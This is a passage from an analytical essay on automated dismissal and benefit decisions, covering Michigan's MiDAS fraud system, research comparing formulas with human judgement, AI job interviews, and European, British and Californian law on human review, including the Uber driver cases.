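Investigators' findings were reversed less often, but 44% is still a very high reversal rate. The cases the system referred to them may have differed from the others, so the gap doesn't measure how much they improved decisions. Investigators could also apply the same logic trees. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), a progress report on the cases with staff involvement, attributes 72% of the reversals to the averaging of quarterly wages. An investigator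 who accepted that method would repeat its mistakes.

### What Michigan's officials knew

The lawsuits show that officials could be confused about who had made a decision, even with the records in front of them. An agency witness who reviewed the file of Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff, concluded that an examiner had made the findings against her. But each of the final steps was marked "batch", the system's label for an automatic change, and they took place within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An employee had opened the cases, which may explain the witness's answer.

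In its second opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, from March 2021, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes what senior staff knew. Sharon Moffet-Massey became director in April 2014, when the system was already largely in place. Her name appeared on the questionnaires under the words "authorized by", but she testified she was unaware of any problems. The head of debt collection said she knew nothing of a 93% error rate and had no power to stop collecting.

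Other people at the agency could still tell that something was wrong. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the fraud logic trees and that the agency ignored him. Moffet-Massey ended the automatic findings in August 2015 because staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. By then the agency had spent nearly two years using a process that didn't depend on their judgement.

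The news site Bridge Michigan reports that the agency laid off about 400 full-time and part-time employees, a third of its workforce, a year before it installed MiDAS. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reports that hundreds of them had previously investigated fraud claims. With so few investigators left, the agency would have struggled to check tens of thousands of findings even if the director had ordered it.

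The agency may also have wanted less of the judgement its staff had been using. CSG, a consulting firm it hired, advised it to change a culture in which employees were reluctant to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh. CSG also recommended that an examiner review MiDAS's proposed decisions, but the agency let the system issue findings without that review.

The loss was temporary. After August 2015 trained staff made all fraud findings, and by August 2017 the agency had reviewed more than 60,000 old ones. It was much slower to explain what had happened. The political news service Gongwer reports that Michelle Beebe, who took over as director in 2017, said she could not spare the time to work out what had gone wrong under her predecessors. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records suggesting that a fault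 in importing data left the system without some of the information it needed.

People waited years for compensation. Grant Bauserman received a bill for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested before the deadline, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June. It declared its findings void that September and returned his money. In 2022, a majority of the Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* that he and others could seek damages from the state.

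The State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement in October 2022, covering only people whose money the state had first taken on or after 9 March 2015. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that a court approved the settlement in January 2024 for about 3,000 people, which works out at roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees. This was separate from the $20.8 million in refunds that the agency had announced in 2017. A federal appeals court also criticised the system, but Ferguson (2023) reports in *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* that the court decided the agency's leaders should not have to face a jury.

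### Is an accurate decision enough?

The Michigan findings were mostly wrong, so people had reason to object to them however the agency had reached them. The philosopher John Danaher makes a more ambitious argument in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He thinks decisions can lose legitimacy when people cannot follow them, even if they are accurate. "Algocracy" is his word for government by algorithm. His argument runs roughly as follows:

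1. Public decisions need acceptable procedures as well as good results.
2. An acceptable procedure lets people understand the decision and take some part in it.
3. Public bodies increasingly rely on algorithms that people cannot understand, because the workings are secret or too complex.
4. These decisions therefore become less legitimate, even when the algorithms improve the results.

Danaher compares this with government by experts. Even if a small group knew best, other people could reasonably refuse to obey orders that nobody could justify to them. He doubts that society can solve the problem easily, because refusing to use algorithms means giving up their benefits, and attempts to make algorithms understandable may not keep up with them.

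The Houston ruling fits this argument well, since Smith objected to the secrecy of the scores without finding them inaccurate. But Danaher was writing about public bodies. The argument applies to Grant only if a private employer also owes people reasons when it takes away their livelihood. Many people would accept that it does, but employment law in much of the United States does not require employers to give a reason.

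The hardest cases for Danaher are those where the process people can understand is less accurate. Suppose an opaque program makes five wrongful dismissals in every 100, while managers who can explain their decisions make 20. Clear reasons help half of those 20 people win their appeals, which leaves ten. Choosing the managers would still mean five more people wrongly losing their jobs, and someone who prefers the managers has to explain why that is justified so that others can follow the process.

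But an employer can only know that the program is right 95% of the time if people who can judge the cases without it have checked its decisions. The Houston district had no such check on its scores, and Michigan's agency ran its system for nearly two years before ending the automatic findings. So even someone who cares only about accuracy has a reason to want decisions that people can examine.

Danaher's critics can reply that human reasons are often no clearer. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none gave its position as a reason. They cited qualities such as the knit, which was the same in every pair.

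A manager may similarly dislike an employee first and find a reason afterwards. This is common enough that US courts have a word, "pretext", for a stated reason that hides the real one. A recruiter whom Surati and colleagues interviewed admitted that her bias was "so imbued in all of our hiring". If Grant says that he dismissed Ruth for being slow, he may be lying or sincerely mistaken.

This reply shows that a person's explanation can be as unreliable as a program's, but the two aren't equally hard to test. A tribunal can question Grant, compare his answer with his emails, and ask why he kept a slower picker, but he can't decide again as though he had never met Ruth. An expert with access to the program can rerun it with only her aisle changed and see whether her score moves. Software could therefore make dismissals easier to examine, unless the supplier keeps the program secret or nobody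 saves what the manager asked the chatbot.

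## Were human managers better at these decisions?

The critics' claims matter most if managers like Grant, Ruth's manager in our hypothetical warehouse, used to make good decisions. Psychologists have been collecting evidence against that assumption since the 1950s. If Grant's judgement is as poor as that evidence suggests, Ruth might be better off when a program replaces him.

### Why a formula can beat an expert

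In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas, on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole. In every study the formula did at least as well as the experts, though many of the formulas were crude.

Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled studies of hiring and university admissions. Predictions were consistently worse when people combined the information in their heads than when a formula combined it, even if those people knew the job and the organisation well. For job performance, using a formula improved predictions by more than 50%.

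That figure refers to the correlation between the prediction and the later result, so it sounds more impressive than it is. If managers' predictions had a correlation of 0.30 with performance and a formula's had 0.45, the managers would correctly pick the better performer from two random new employees about 60% of the time, and the formula about 65%. Both are often wrong, but over thousands of decisions the difference affects many people.

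Much of a formula's advantage comes from consistency. Grant might give attendance a lot of weight on the morning after someone failed to turn up, and hardly think about it a week later, so two workers with identical records could get different verdicts. This variation has nothing to do with the workers, so it can only make his predictions worse. His predictions might have a correlation of 0.40 with actual outcomes if he always weighed the facts in his usual way. If his changing moods doubled the variance of those predictions, the correlation would fall to 0.28. A formula that used his usual weights would therefore predict better than he does, even though it contains nothing he doesn't know.

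The choice of weights matters less than people expect. Suppose two measures each have a correlation of 0.30 with performance and 0.50 with each other. Weighting them equally gives a correlation with performance of about 0.35. Giving one measure three times the weight of the other gives 0.33, and ignoring one gives 0.30. The psychologists Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed in 1974 that even random weights could beat expert judges, as long as each measure counted in the right direction.

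Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, compared experts' predictions with predictions from random weights, using three sets of hiring data covering 847 people. Random weights that stayed the same for every candidate reliably predicted better than the experts. In two of the three sets, the experts' accuracy was within the range that completely random weights produced.

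These studies mostly compare ways of combining information, and people may still be needed to collect it. In one of the early comparisons that Meehl discussed, the equation used psychiatric staff's rather vague impressions of their patients. Grant might weigh 40 measurements poorly and still be the only person who can find out what is in Ruth's aisle.

Meehl also gave the classic example of when to overrule a formula. It may predict, with good reason, that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore it. The heavy pet food in Ruth's case is the same kind of exception. But a manager who is allowed to overrule the formula for such exceptions may also overrule it on a hunch.

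### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied how managers at 15 firms used their discretion when hiring for low-skilled service work similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating and were encouraged to use it, but could hire whomever they preferred.

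Staff turnover was the firms' main problem. Of the employees whose jobs had ended, half had left within 99 days. Hoffman and colleagues compared locations that introduced the test at different times and estimated that it lengthened employees' stays by about 25%. They then asked whether managers got better results by overruling the test.

An exception was counted each time a manager hired an applicant over a higher-rated one who went unhired. The exception rate was the number of exceptions divided by the largest number possible. For example, suppose a manager has two places to fill and chooses from three green applicants and two lower-rated yellow ones. Hiring one of each passes over two greens for a yellow, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, the maximum, so the manager's exception rate is 33%. The average rate was 22%.

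Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 6–7% shorter stays, or about a week for a typical employee. Hoffman and colleagues also had data on output per hour for a smaller group of workers, and found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for more productive staff.

This was not an experiment, and Hoffman and colleagues could not see job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had turned the job down would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. This is less likely in groups with at least as many green applicants as places, and the result held when they looked only at those groups. They also compared people hired as exceptions with higher-rated applicants whom the same manager passed over and then hired in a later month. Those passed over for a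 red applicant stayed 12–14% longer than the red applicant did. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4% longer, but that estimate is imprecise.

So these managers were probably making too many exceptions, like the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment who lost accuracy by overruling good advice. But the managers who made the most exceptions may account for much of the harm, and a ban on exceptions would also stop any manager who was using real knowledge. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* similarly says that such studies do not establish that less discretion is always better.

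The managers also had little chance to acquire that knowledge. They were recruiters who generally did not supervise the people they hired, and the employees worked alone on one simple task. Hoffman and colleagues cite other research that found managers' discretion over performance valuable in a high-skilled service profession. Grant has watched Ruth work for two years, so he knows more about her work than a recruiter would, but he has also had more time to develop a dislike of her.

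### An AI that asks the questions

In a more recent experiment, *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested AI job interviews with a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines. From about 70,000 applications, they randomly assigned eligible applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer or a choice between the two. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Applicants also took a language and reasoning test.

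In all three groups, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test results and decided whether to make an offer. AI replaced people only in collecting the information.

| Of every 10,000 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 870 | 973 |
| Started the job | 563 | 662 |
| Were still employed a month later | 462 | 542 |

Offers rose by 12%, job starts by 18%, and the number still employed after a month by 17%. Nearly half of the company's recruiters who answered a survey had predicted that retention would be lower with AI, and only 13% that it would be higher.

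The AI group had more employees remaining after a month because more of its applicants received offers and started work. Among those who started, 82% in each group were still there a month later. The extra offers did not go to obviously worse workers. Among people who left, the employer had ended the job in about 41% of cases in each group. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

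The researchers attribute the gain to more consistent interviews that drew out more relevant information, which fits what Meehl and Dawes found. Half of the AI's interviews covered at least 10 of the 14 topics in the guide, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews.

But the experiment also changed whether recruiters were judging their own interviews. They had interviewed one group of applicants themselves and had never spoken to the other, and they gave the second group higher interview scores. Someone who has just struggled through an awkward phone call may mark it more harshly than someone who reads the transcript. An employer could separate the two explanations by having one recruiter conduct the interview and another judge it. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company after the study.

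When applicants had a choice, 78% chose the AI. This may reflect convenience as much as trust, because applicants could talk to the AI straight away instead of waiting for a recruiter. The AI also rang applicants who did not choose in time, explained how it worked and asked which they preferred. Applicants who chose the AI had slightly lower test scores on average. According to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, a follow-up analysis found that weaker applicants could end up worse off if employers treated the choice as a sign of ability.

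*Better Together* (2025) reports a larger gain from AI interviews. When employers chose finalists using reports from AI interviews, the share who passed the final interview was about 20 percentage points higher than when employers used résumés. But any interview usually reveals things that a résumé doesn't, so this comparison can't show that AI interviews are better than human ones.

### Gender balance at a Danish job site

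A formula could predict well and still treat some groups unfairly. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Mesut Kaya and Toine Bogers examined how often recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, contacted women and men about 58,765 vacancies. For each vacancy, software suggested 100 candidates, which the recruiter could look at or ignore.

Kaya and Bogers compared women's and men's chances of being contacted by recruiters. When recruiters ignored the software's suggestions, a woman's chance was 81% of a man's. It would have been 70% if they had contacted only the software's top choices. When they looked at the suggestions and then searched for more candidates themselves, it was 85%.

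This is some evidence for keeping people involved. But recruiters chose when to use the suggestions, partly based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed, so the vacancies in the two groups may have differed. The ratio also compares women and men across the whole database, whatever their occupation, so a month with many vacancies for electricians would lower it even if every recruiter were fair. Kaya and Bogers also had no data on who was hired, and Kaya works for Jobindex.

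The researchers suspect that the software learned its preference for men from recruiters' past choices, made when the site still showed candidates' names and photographs. If so, the recruiters who improved on its suggestions were partly correcting their own or their colleagues' earlier bias.

### The missing half of the evidence

Researchers can study hiring because everyone hired goes on to do something measurable, such as staying for a month or leaving. A dismissal removes that evidence, as it would in Ruth's case, because no one can see how the worker would have done in the job. Grant can still observe any poor workers he keeps, so he will find out that he was too lenient far more often than that he was too harsh.

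The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that people develop reliable intuition only in fairly predictable settings where they can learn from the results. Dismissals offer little predictability or feedback, so 20 years of experience may have made Grant more confident without making him much more accurate.

A program has the same problem. Developers can train it on past dismissals, but it will then predict whom managers would dismiss rather than who deserves it. They can instead train it on the performance of people who stayed, but those people may differ from the ones who left. Its accuracy would look measurable, but the records would leave out the people it might have been wrong about.

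An employer could recover some of the missing evidence by comparing strict and lenient managers. Suppose it randomly assigns similar workers to two managers, and one dismisses ten in every 100 while the other dismisses 20. If the managers broadly agree about who the weakest workers are, the lenient one keeps ten people whom the strict one would have dismissed, and their later work shows whether those extra dismissals were justified. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges in a similar way to study bail decisions, and found that an algorithm could choose whom to detain better than the judges did. But courts handle many thousands of such cases, while few employers dismiss enough people to make this comparison or would assign staff at random.

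### Favouritism and inconsistency

Researchers can test whether managers treat similar people alike without knowing who deserved to be dismissed. The economists Laura Giuliano, David Levine and Jonathan Leonard (2011) studied a large American retail company in which hundreds of stores changed managers. They looked at dismissals, promotions and resignations, and found that employees usually fared better under a manager of their own race, though not for every combination of races. They compared the same stores under different managers, so fixed differences between stores can't explain the result.

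Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found a double standard in how firms treated American financial advisers, whose misconduct is a matter of public record. After an incident of misconduct, women were 20% more likely than men to lose their jobs, even though the women's misconduct tended to be less costly. The gap was smaller at firms with more women in management. That pattern is hard to explain by anything employers may have known about the advisers that the public record left out.

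Performance ratings, which often help to decide who is dismissed, also vary a lot depending on who gives them. Steven Scullen, Michael Mount and Maynard Goff (2000) analysed ratings of nearly 4,500 managers by their bosses, colleagues and subordinates. Individual raters' habits and leanings accounted for more than half of the variation, far more than the performance of the people being rated.

A fixed rule would remove some of this unequal treatment. If a firm dismissed every adviser whose misconduct cost clients more than a set amount, men and women with the same record would get the same result. Ruth could also reasonably prefer a program to a manager who has disliked her for years.

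But consistency helps only if the rule is reasonable. The Monday list underrates everyone in the pet food aisle every week. Managers at least make different mistakes, so a worker whom one manager misjudges may do well under the next. If every warehouse in the region used the same ranking, a good worker whom it underrated couldn't get a fairer rating by moving to another of them.

### What an accurate dismissal leaves out

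James Loudermill, a security guard for the Cleveland school board, wrote on his job application that he had never been convicted of a felony. When the board discovered a conviction for grand larceny, it dismissed him for dishonesty without letting him respond. He said he had thought the offence was a misdemeanour. In 1985 the US Supreme Court held that public employees with a right to keep their jobs must have a chance to respond before they are dismissed. It reasoned that even when the facts are clear, it may not be clear whether dismissal is appropriate.

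A program that compared applications with criminal records would have correctly flagged Loudermill's conviction, but it would have missed what he most wanted to say, which was that he had honestly misunderstood it. Better prediction can't settle whether someone should be dismissed for an honest misunderstanding, because that isn't a matter of prediction. Similarly, a program might correctly forecast that an employee caring for a dying parent will work slowly for the next six months, but the employer still has to decide whether that is a good reason to dismiss her.

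People also seem to want more from a procedure than correct results. In the experiment in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), participants chose between descriptions of hiring processes. They were 29 percentage points more likely to choose a process in which a person made the final decision after suggestions from AI than one in which AI decided alone. A right to appeal, a right to opt out and an audit for bias also made a process more attractive, but by less.

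The researchers then varied how often the system made mistakes. Someone who wants an appeal only to correct mistakes should value it more when mistakes are more common. But the value participants placed on these three safeguards changed by less than five percentage points. The experiment could not confirm that the value of human involvement was equally stable. Participants may have paid little attention to the error rates, as people often do with numbers in a description. People about to lose a job may also want different things than job applicants do, because they have more to explain and more at stake.

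### When is lost judgement a loss?

Someone who says that delegation destroys valuable judgement has to show that the judgement was good, that people still need it when the software fails, or that exercising it has value of its own.

The evidence that human judgement was good is weakest where managers combine scores to judge people they barely know. If recruiters lose that skill, applicants may be no worse off. Managers are more plausibly good at noticing facts that nobody recorded, such as what is in Ruth's aisle. But researchers have not measured how often managers notice such facts before a dismissal, or how often those who do also sack people they dislike.

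Even mediocre judgement can help when the software is wrong. Suppose the program is wrong about ten of 100 workers. Grant, judging alone, would be right about 68 of the 100, including five of the ten the program gets wrong. He would disagree with the program 32 times and be right in only five of those cases. If his employer accepted all his objections, accuracy would fall from 90% to 68%. But if it investigated them instead, it could find half of the program's mistakes by looking closely at 32 cases rather than 100. Grant's judgement is much worse than the program's but still worth keeping as long as he makes different mistakes, which he might not do if he had learned the job entirely from the program's lists.

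The value of exercising judgement doesn't depend on accuracy. Someone may believe that anyone who takes away a person's livelihood should first listen to them and be prepared to defend the decision, even if a program would have reached the same result. On that view, an employer that automates dismissals loses something even if its program never makes a mistake. But this is a loss only if its managers used to listen to employees before dismissing them, rather than just signing the letters.

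## Does requiring a human decision-maker prevent the loss?

Lawmakers who worry about automated dismissal have mostly responded by requiring a person to take part in the decision. Such a rule is meant to protect workers from decisions that nobody considered. It can do that without preserving managers' ability to judge, which is a separate aim. Grant, the invented warehouse manager, could follow the rule every Monday while his judgement got worse.

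### What European law forbids

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Losing a job clearly qualifies. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An employer that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the worker ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

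Because of the word "solely", the rule covers the program that ends Ruth's employment without Grant, but perhaps not the Monday list, because Grant signs the letters. If any signature were enough to exempt a decision, an employer could avoid the rule by paying someone to click "approve". Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes a warning that people may rubber-stamp a decision because they lack the time, context or skills to make it properly.

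European data protection authorities treat a decision that a person merely rubber-stamps as solely automated. Lawyers call the alternative "meaningful human involvement", which here means review by a person with the information, competence, time and authority to reach a different result. Article 22 of the GDPR mentions none of these requirements, so courts have had to decide what counts, usually from a company's own description of what its staff do.

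### Uber's drivers in the Amsterdam courts

Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so drivers from several countries have sued it there. The first judgment, dated 24 February 2021 and published in April, concerned five British drivers and one Dutch driver whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud, such as sharing an account. The court held that software alone had decided to remove them. According to UNLEASH's *HR tech gone wrong?* (2021), the court ordered Uber to restore the accounts within a week and pay more than €100,000 in compensation.

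But the ruling was a default judgment. Uber had not defended the case, which it said it had not known about, so the court heard only the drivers' account. The ruling is therefore poor evidence of what Uber's staff did. Uber maintained that a person always examined the software's findings before the company closed an account.

One British driver, Abdifatah Abdalla, also lost his licence after Uber reported his removal to Transport for London, the city's transport authority. This meant he could no longer drive for rival apps, and he took a lower-paid delivery job. A magistrates' court later ordered the authority to restore his licence and criticised it for accepting Uber's evidence without investigating. The authority said that it always requires and reviews an operator's evidence. If the magistrates were right, the authority had the power to disagree with Uber but did not judge the case for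 itself.

In March 2021 the same Amsterdam court ruled on a case that Uber did defend. Uber said its software only flagged possible fraud, which a specialist team then investigated. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making* adds that two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account. The court accepted this as meaningful human involvement. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *The Ola & Uber judgments*, explain that the drivers had not contested Uber's description of the process, and Dutch civil courts treat an uncontested statement as proven.

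The drivers therefore had no right to learn how the fraud software worked. In a case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court found that software alone had docked drivers' pay for rides classified as invalid, and ordered Ola to explain the main criteria. A driver who lost part of a fare could thus be entitled to a better explanation than one who lost their account, because two people had agreed to close the account.

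The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed much of the Uber ruling on 4 April 2023. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, describes the same arrangement of fraud software followed by two employees, who were instructed to look at other facts as well. This time the court asked how those employees had influenced the outcome, and Uber did not explain this well enough. There was no sign that anyone had contacted three of the four drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, another summary, says the court also had no examples or figures for staff speaking to a suspended driver before making a final decision. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

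The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and the court accepted that as plausible evidence of real human involvement.

Uber's description of its process had hardly changed between the two rulings, but the appeal judges asked for proof of it. They found that Uber had failed to show its reviewers were careful, but did not establish that the reviewers were careless. A company that kept notes of its reviews, including those that ended with a driver keeping the account, would have a much stronger case. An interview also helps in court, but a company could hold a five-minute call with every driver without ever changing a decision.

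The drivers won, but they did not get their information quickly. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had still not complied in two of the cases and owed €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. The drivers' union, ADCU, says in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that Uber had supplied more details of its human review but nothing meaningful about the automated part.

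The largest penalty came in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French authority that worked on the case, software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud and suspended or permanently removed others for low ratings, with no human involvement. Uber will appeal and denies ever having automated permanent removals, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company says that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

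A fine of that size gives other companies a strong reason to involve people. It helps the drivers less, because the conduct dates from 2018 to 2022 and the French complaint from 2020. A driver removed by software in 2018 would have waited eight years for the authority to say that this was illegal, and would still need to claim compensation separately.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 might also apply when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The EU's Court of Justice considered this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked how SCHUFA had scored her, it described its method in general terms, kept the details secret, and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The lender generally would not have those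 details, so she could not get a full explanation from either company.

The court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If the score counted only as preparation, companies could escape Article 22 by dividing the work between them. The court also described the article as a prohibition in principle, so a company has to obey it even if nobody complains.

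If an outside supplier ranked the pickers and Grant approved 199 of every 200 names, Ruth could argue that the supplier had already made the decision. Her case would be less certain if her employer had built the program itself, because the court was particularly concerned about a gap between separate companies. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* reads the judgment as applying even where the decision does not rest on software alone.

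This approach is harder to evade than a rule about signatures, because it depends on what people do with a score. But a high rate of agreement with the score doesn't prove people have stopped thinking, since the score may nearly always be right. And the ruling may not help when software writes the criteria and a person does the scoring, as with some of the recruiters Surati and colleagues interviewed.

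### The law in December 2026

Europe has several newer rules, while Britain has relaxed its version of Article 22 and California has approached the subject partly through privacy law.

| Law | Position in early December 2026 | What it means for dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | In force | No solely automated decision unless an exception applies |
| Platform Work Directive (EU) | Deadline for national laws passed on 2 December | A human must decide to suspend or end a platform worker's account |
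| AI Act (EU) | Duties for employment systems postponed to 2 December 2027 | Employers must assign oversight to competent people with authority |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | In force since early 2026 | Most automated decisions allowed, with a right to human intervention |
| California privacy regulations | Duties on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027 | Notice, and a right to opt out or appeal to a person |

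The Platform Work Directive goes furthest, saying that any decision to restrict, suspend or end a platform worker's account "shall be taken by a human being", with no exception for consent. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and answer a request for review within two weeks. The people who oversee the software must have the authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so, because a reviewer who fears for their job has a reason to approve everything the software decides.

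Ruth's warehouse is not a platform, so the directive would not help her. A directive also does not normally bind a private company until a government writes it into national law. Parekh and Bell's *EU Platform Work Directive* describes uncertainty about how countries would do this. Germany had not published a draft by late September, and its upper house was still asking the government for a bill, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). Couriers' rights may therefore depend for some time on the country they work in.

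The AI Act classes software that informs dismissal, promotion or performance evaluation as high-risk. The software's makers must design it so that people can understand its limits, override it and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. But Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that training and instructions don't reliably prevent this bias, so awareness alone is unlikely to protect much against it.

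In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Under the new test, given in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Parliament wrote the stricter understanding of human review into the statute, but it also made automated decisions easier to justify. The main restrictions now cover decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Adams-Prassl told Oxford Faculty of Law that people in the UK would no longer have a general right to a human decision. They can still contest an automated decision and ask for a person to intervene, but the intervention may come after they have lost their income.

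Ordinary employment law may protect British employees better. A 2021 article on the UK Labour Law Blog argues that an employer could hardly dismiss someone fairly by software alone, because fairness requires a reasonable investigation, a chance to respond and an impartial appeal. Someone would have to ask Ruth what had happened. But this law covers only employees, and they currently need two years' service, which is due to fall to six months in January 2027. Drivers and couriers are the most likely to face automated removal, and many of them are not employees.

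In 2025, California's legislature passed SB 7, which would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. When an employer relied mainly on software, a person would have had to gather and review other evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October, objecting to its broad restrictions and notice requirements. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, introduced another version, SB 947, in 2026.

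The state's privacy agency separately adopted privacy regulations that apply when software replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. To fall outside them, a business needs a person who can interpret the output, considers it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. These conditions describe meaningful involvement well, but they let the business decide how many cases the person reviews in a day.

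### Green's objection

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green argues that such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies that relied on people to oversee public-sector algorithms. Evidence shows that people often can't do this job because they struggle to tell wrong advice from right. In Green's view, requiring their oversight therefore makes a flawed system look acceptable, so an agency adopts it more readily and can blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

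Poland's former system for classifying unemployed people supports Green's concern. Between 2014 and 2019, software sorted them into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100. They reportedly lacked time, and some feared having to justify a change to their superiors. The low figure doesn't show how many classifications were wrong, but it would be surprising if the clerks had agreed with almost all of them after careful thought.

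Green does not propose simply removing the human. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm suited the decision, and produce evidence that the planned oversight worked. The public or its representatives could then reject it. Adams-Prassl similarly thinks lawmakers should pay attention to the people "before, after and around the loop", such as those who choose the system and those who hear complaints.

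However, people do sometimes catch mistakes. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decided which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault had caused the software to show some wrong risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had other information about each family and had heard the caller's concerns. This suggests Green's pessimism is most justified when reviewers see only what the software shows them, as Grant does if he never leaves his office.

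Another reply is that catching mistakes is only one reason to involve a person. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that someone may also be there to treat people with dignity, be accountable, or slow the process down. A manager who misses most of the errors might still give Ruth a proper hearing. But this also supports Green's argument, because lawmakers rarely say which of these jobs they want the person to do, and someone who is good at one may be bad at another.

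Green's remedy would be hard to apply to private employers, which have no public to ask for approval. The nearest equivalent is in German law, which gives employee representatives a say over technology that can monitor performance. Elsewhere, requiring a human decision may be the only rule available, and an employer can answer criticism by pointing to the people who formally decided, as Meta has done.

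### What a reviewer achieves in 1,000 cases

Suppose a program recommends 1,000 dismissals, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer overturns 40% of the wrong ones and 2% of the 950 justified ones. She saves 20 people who should keep their jobs, misses 30, and blocks 19 justified dismissals. The table compares these results with those from no reviewer and from a careless reviewer who rejects 1 in 25 recommendations at random.

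| Reviewer | Wrongful dismissals that stand | Justified dismissals blocked | Share of recommendations overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| Careful | 30 | 19 | 3.9% |
| Careless | 48 | 38 | 4.0% |

The careful reviewer barely reduces the total number of mistakes, since 49 decisions are wrong with her and 50 without her. But most people would consider a wrongful dismissal worse than keeping a poor worker, because the dismissed person may lose their home, while the employer can usually reconsider the case later. If a wrongful dismissal is even twice as bad as keeping a poor worker, the reviewer is well worth having.

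Whether requiring a reviewer helps depends on what the employer would have done without that rule. If it would have let the program act alone, the rule saves 20 jobs. But the directors may have agreed to let software choose 1,000 people only because they believed a reviewer would catch nearly every mistake. In that case, the rule may have contributed to the 30 remaining wrongful dismissals. Even then, it might not have made things worse, because managers working without software would also have made mistakes, possibly more than 30. Green's objection is strongest when the old process was good and the reassurance of human review persuaded the employer to replace it.

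The reviewer may also catch fewer mistakes over time. If she pays less attention because mistakes are so rare, and catches 20% of them instead of 40%, 40 wrongful dismissals will stand. She would still meet any rule that required only her presence. A court might eventually ask for evidence of her work, as the Amsterdam appeal judges did, but it would see only the cases that workers brought after losing their jobs.

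### Ways to keep judgement in use

Nobody has tested the following measures on real dismissals, so the evidence comes from other settings. The case is strongest for having someone with authority hear the worker, and for asking managers to form a view before they see the software's output. It is weakest for counting overrides without checking whether those overrides were right.

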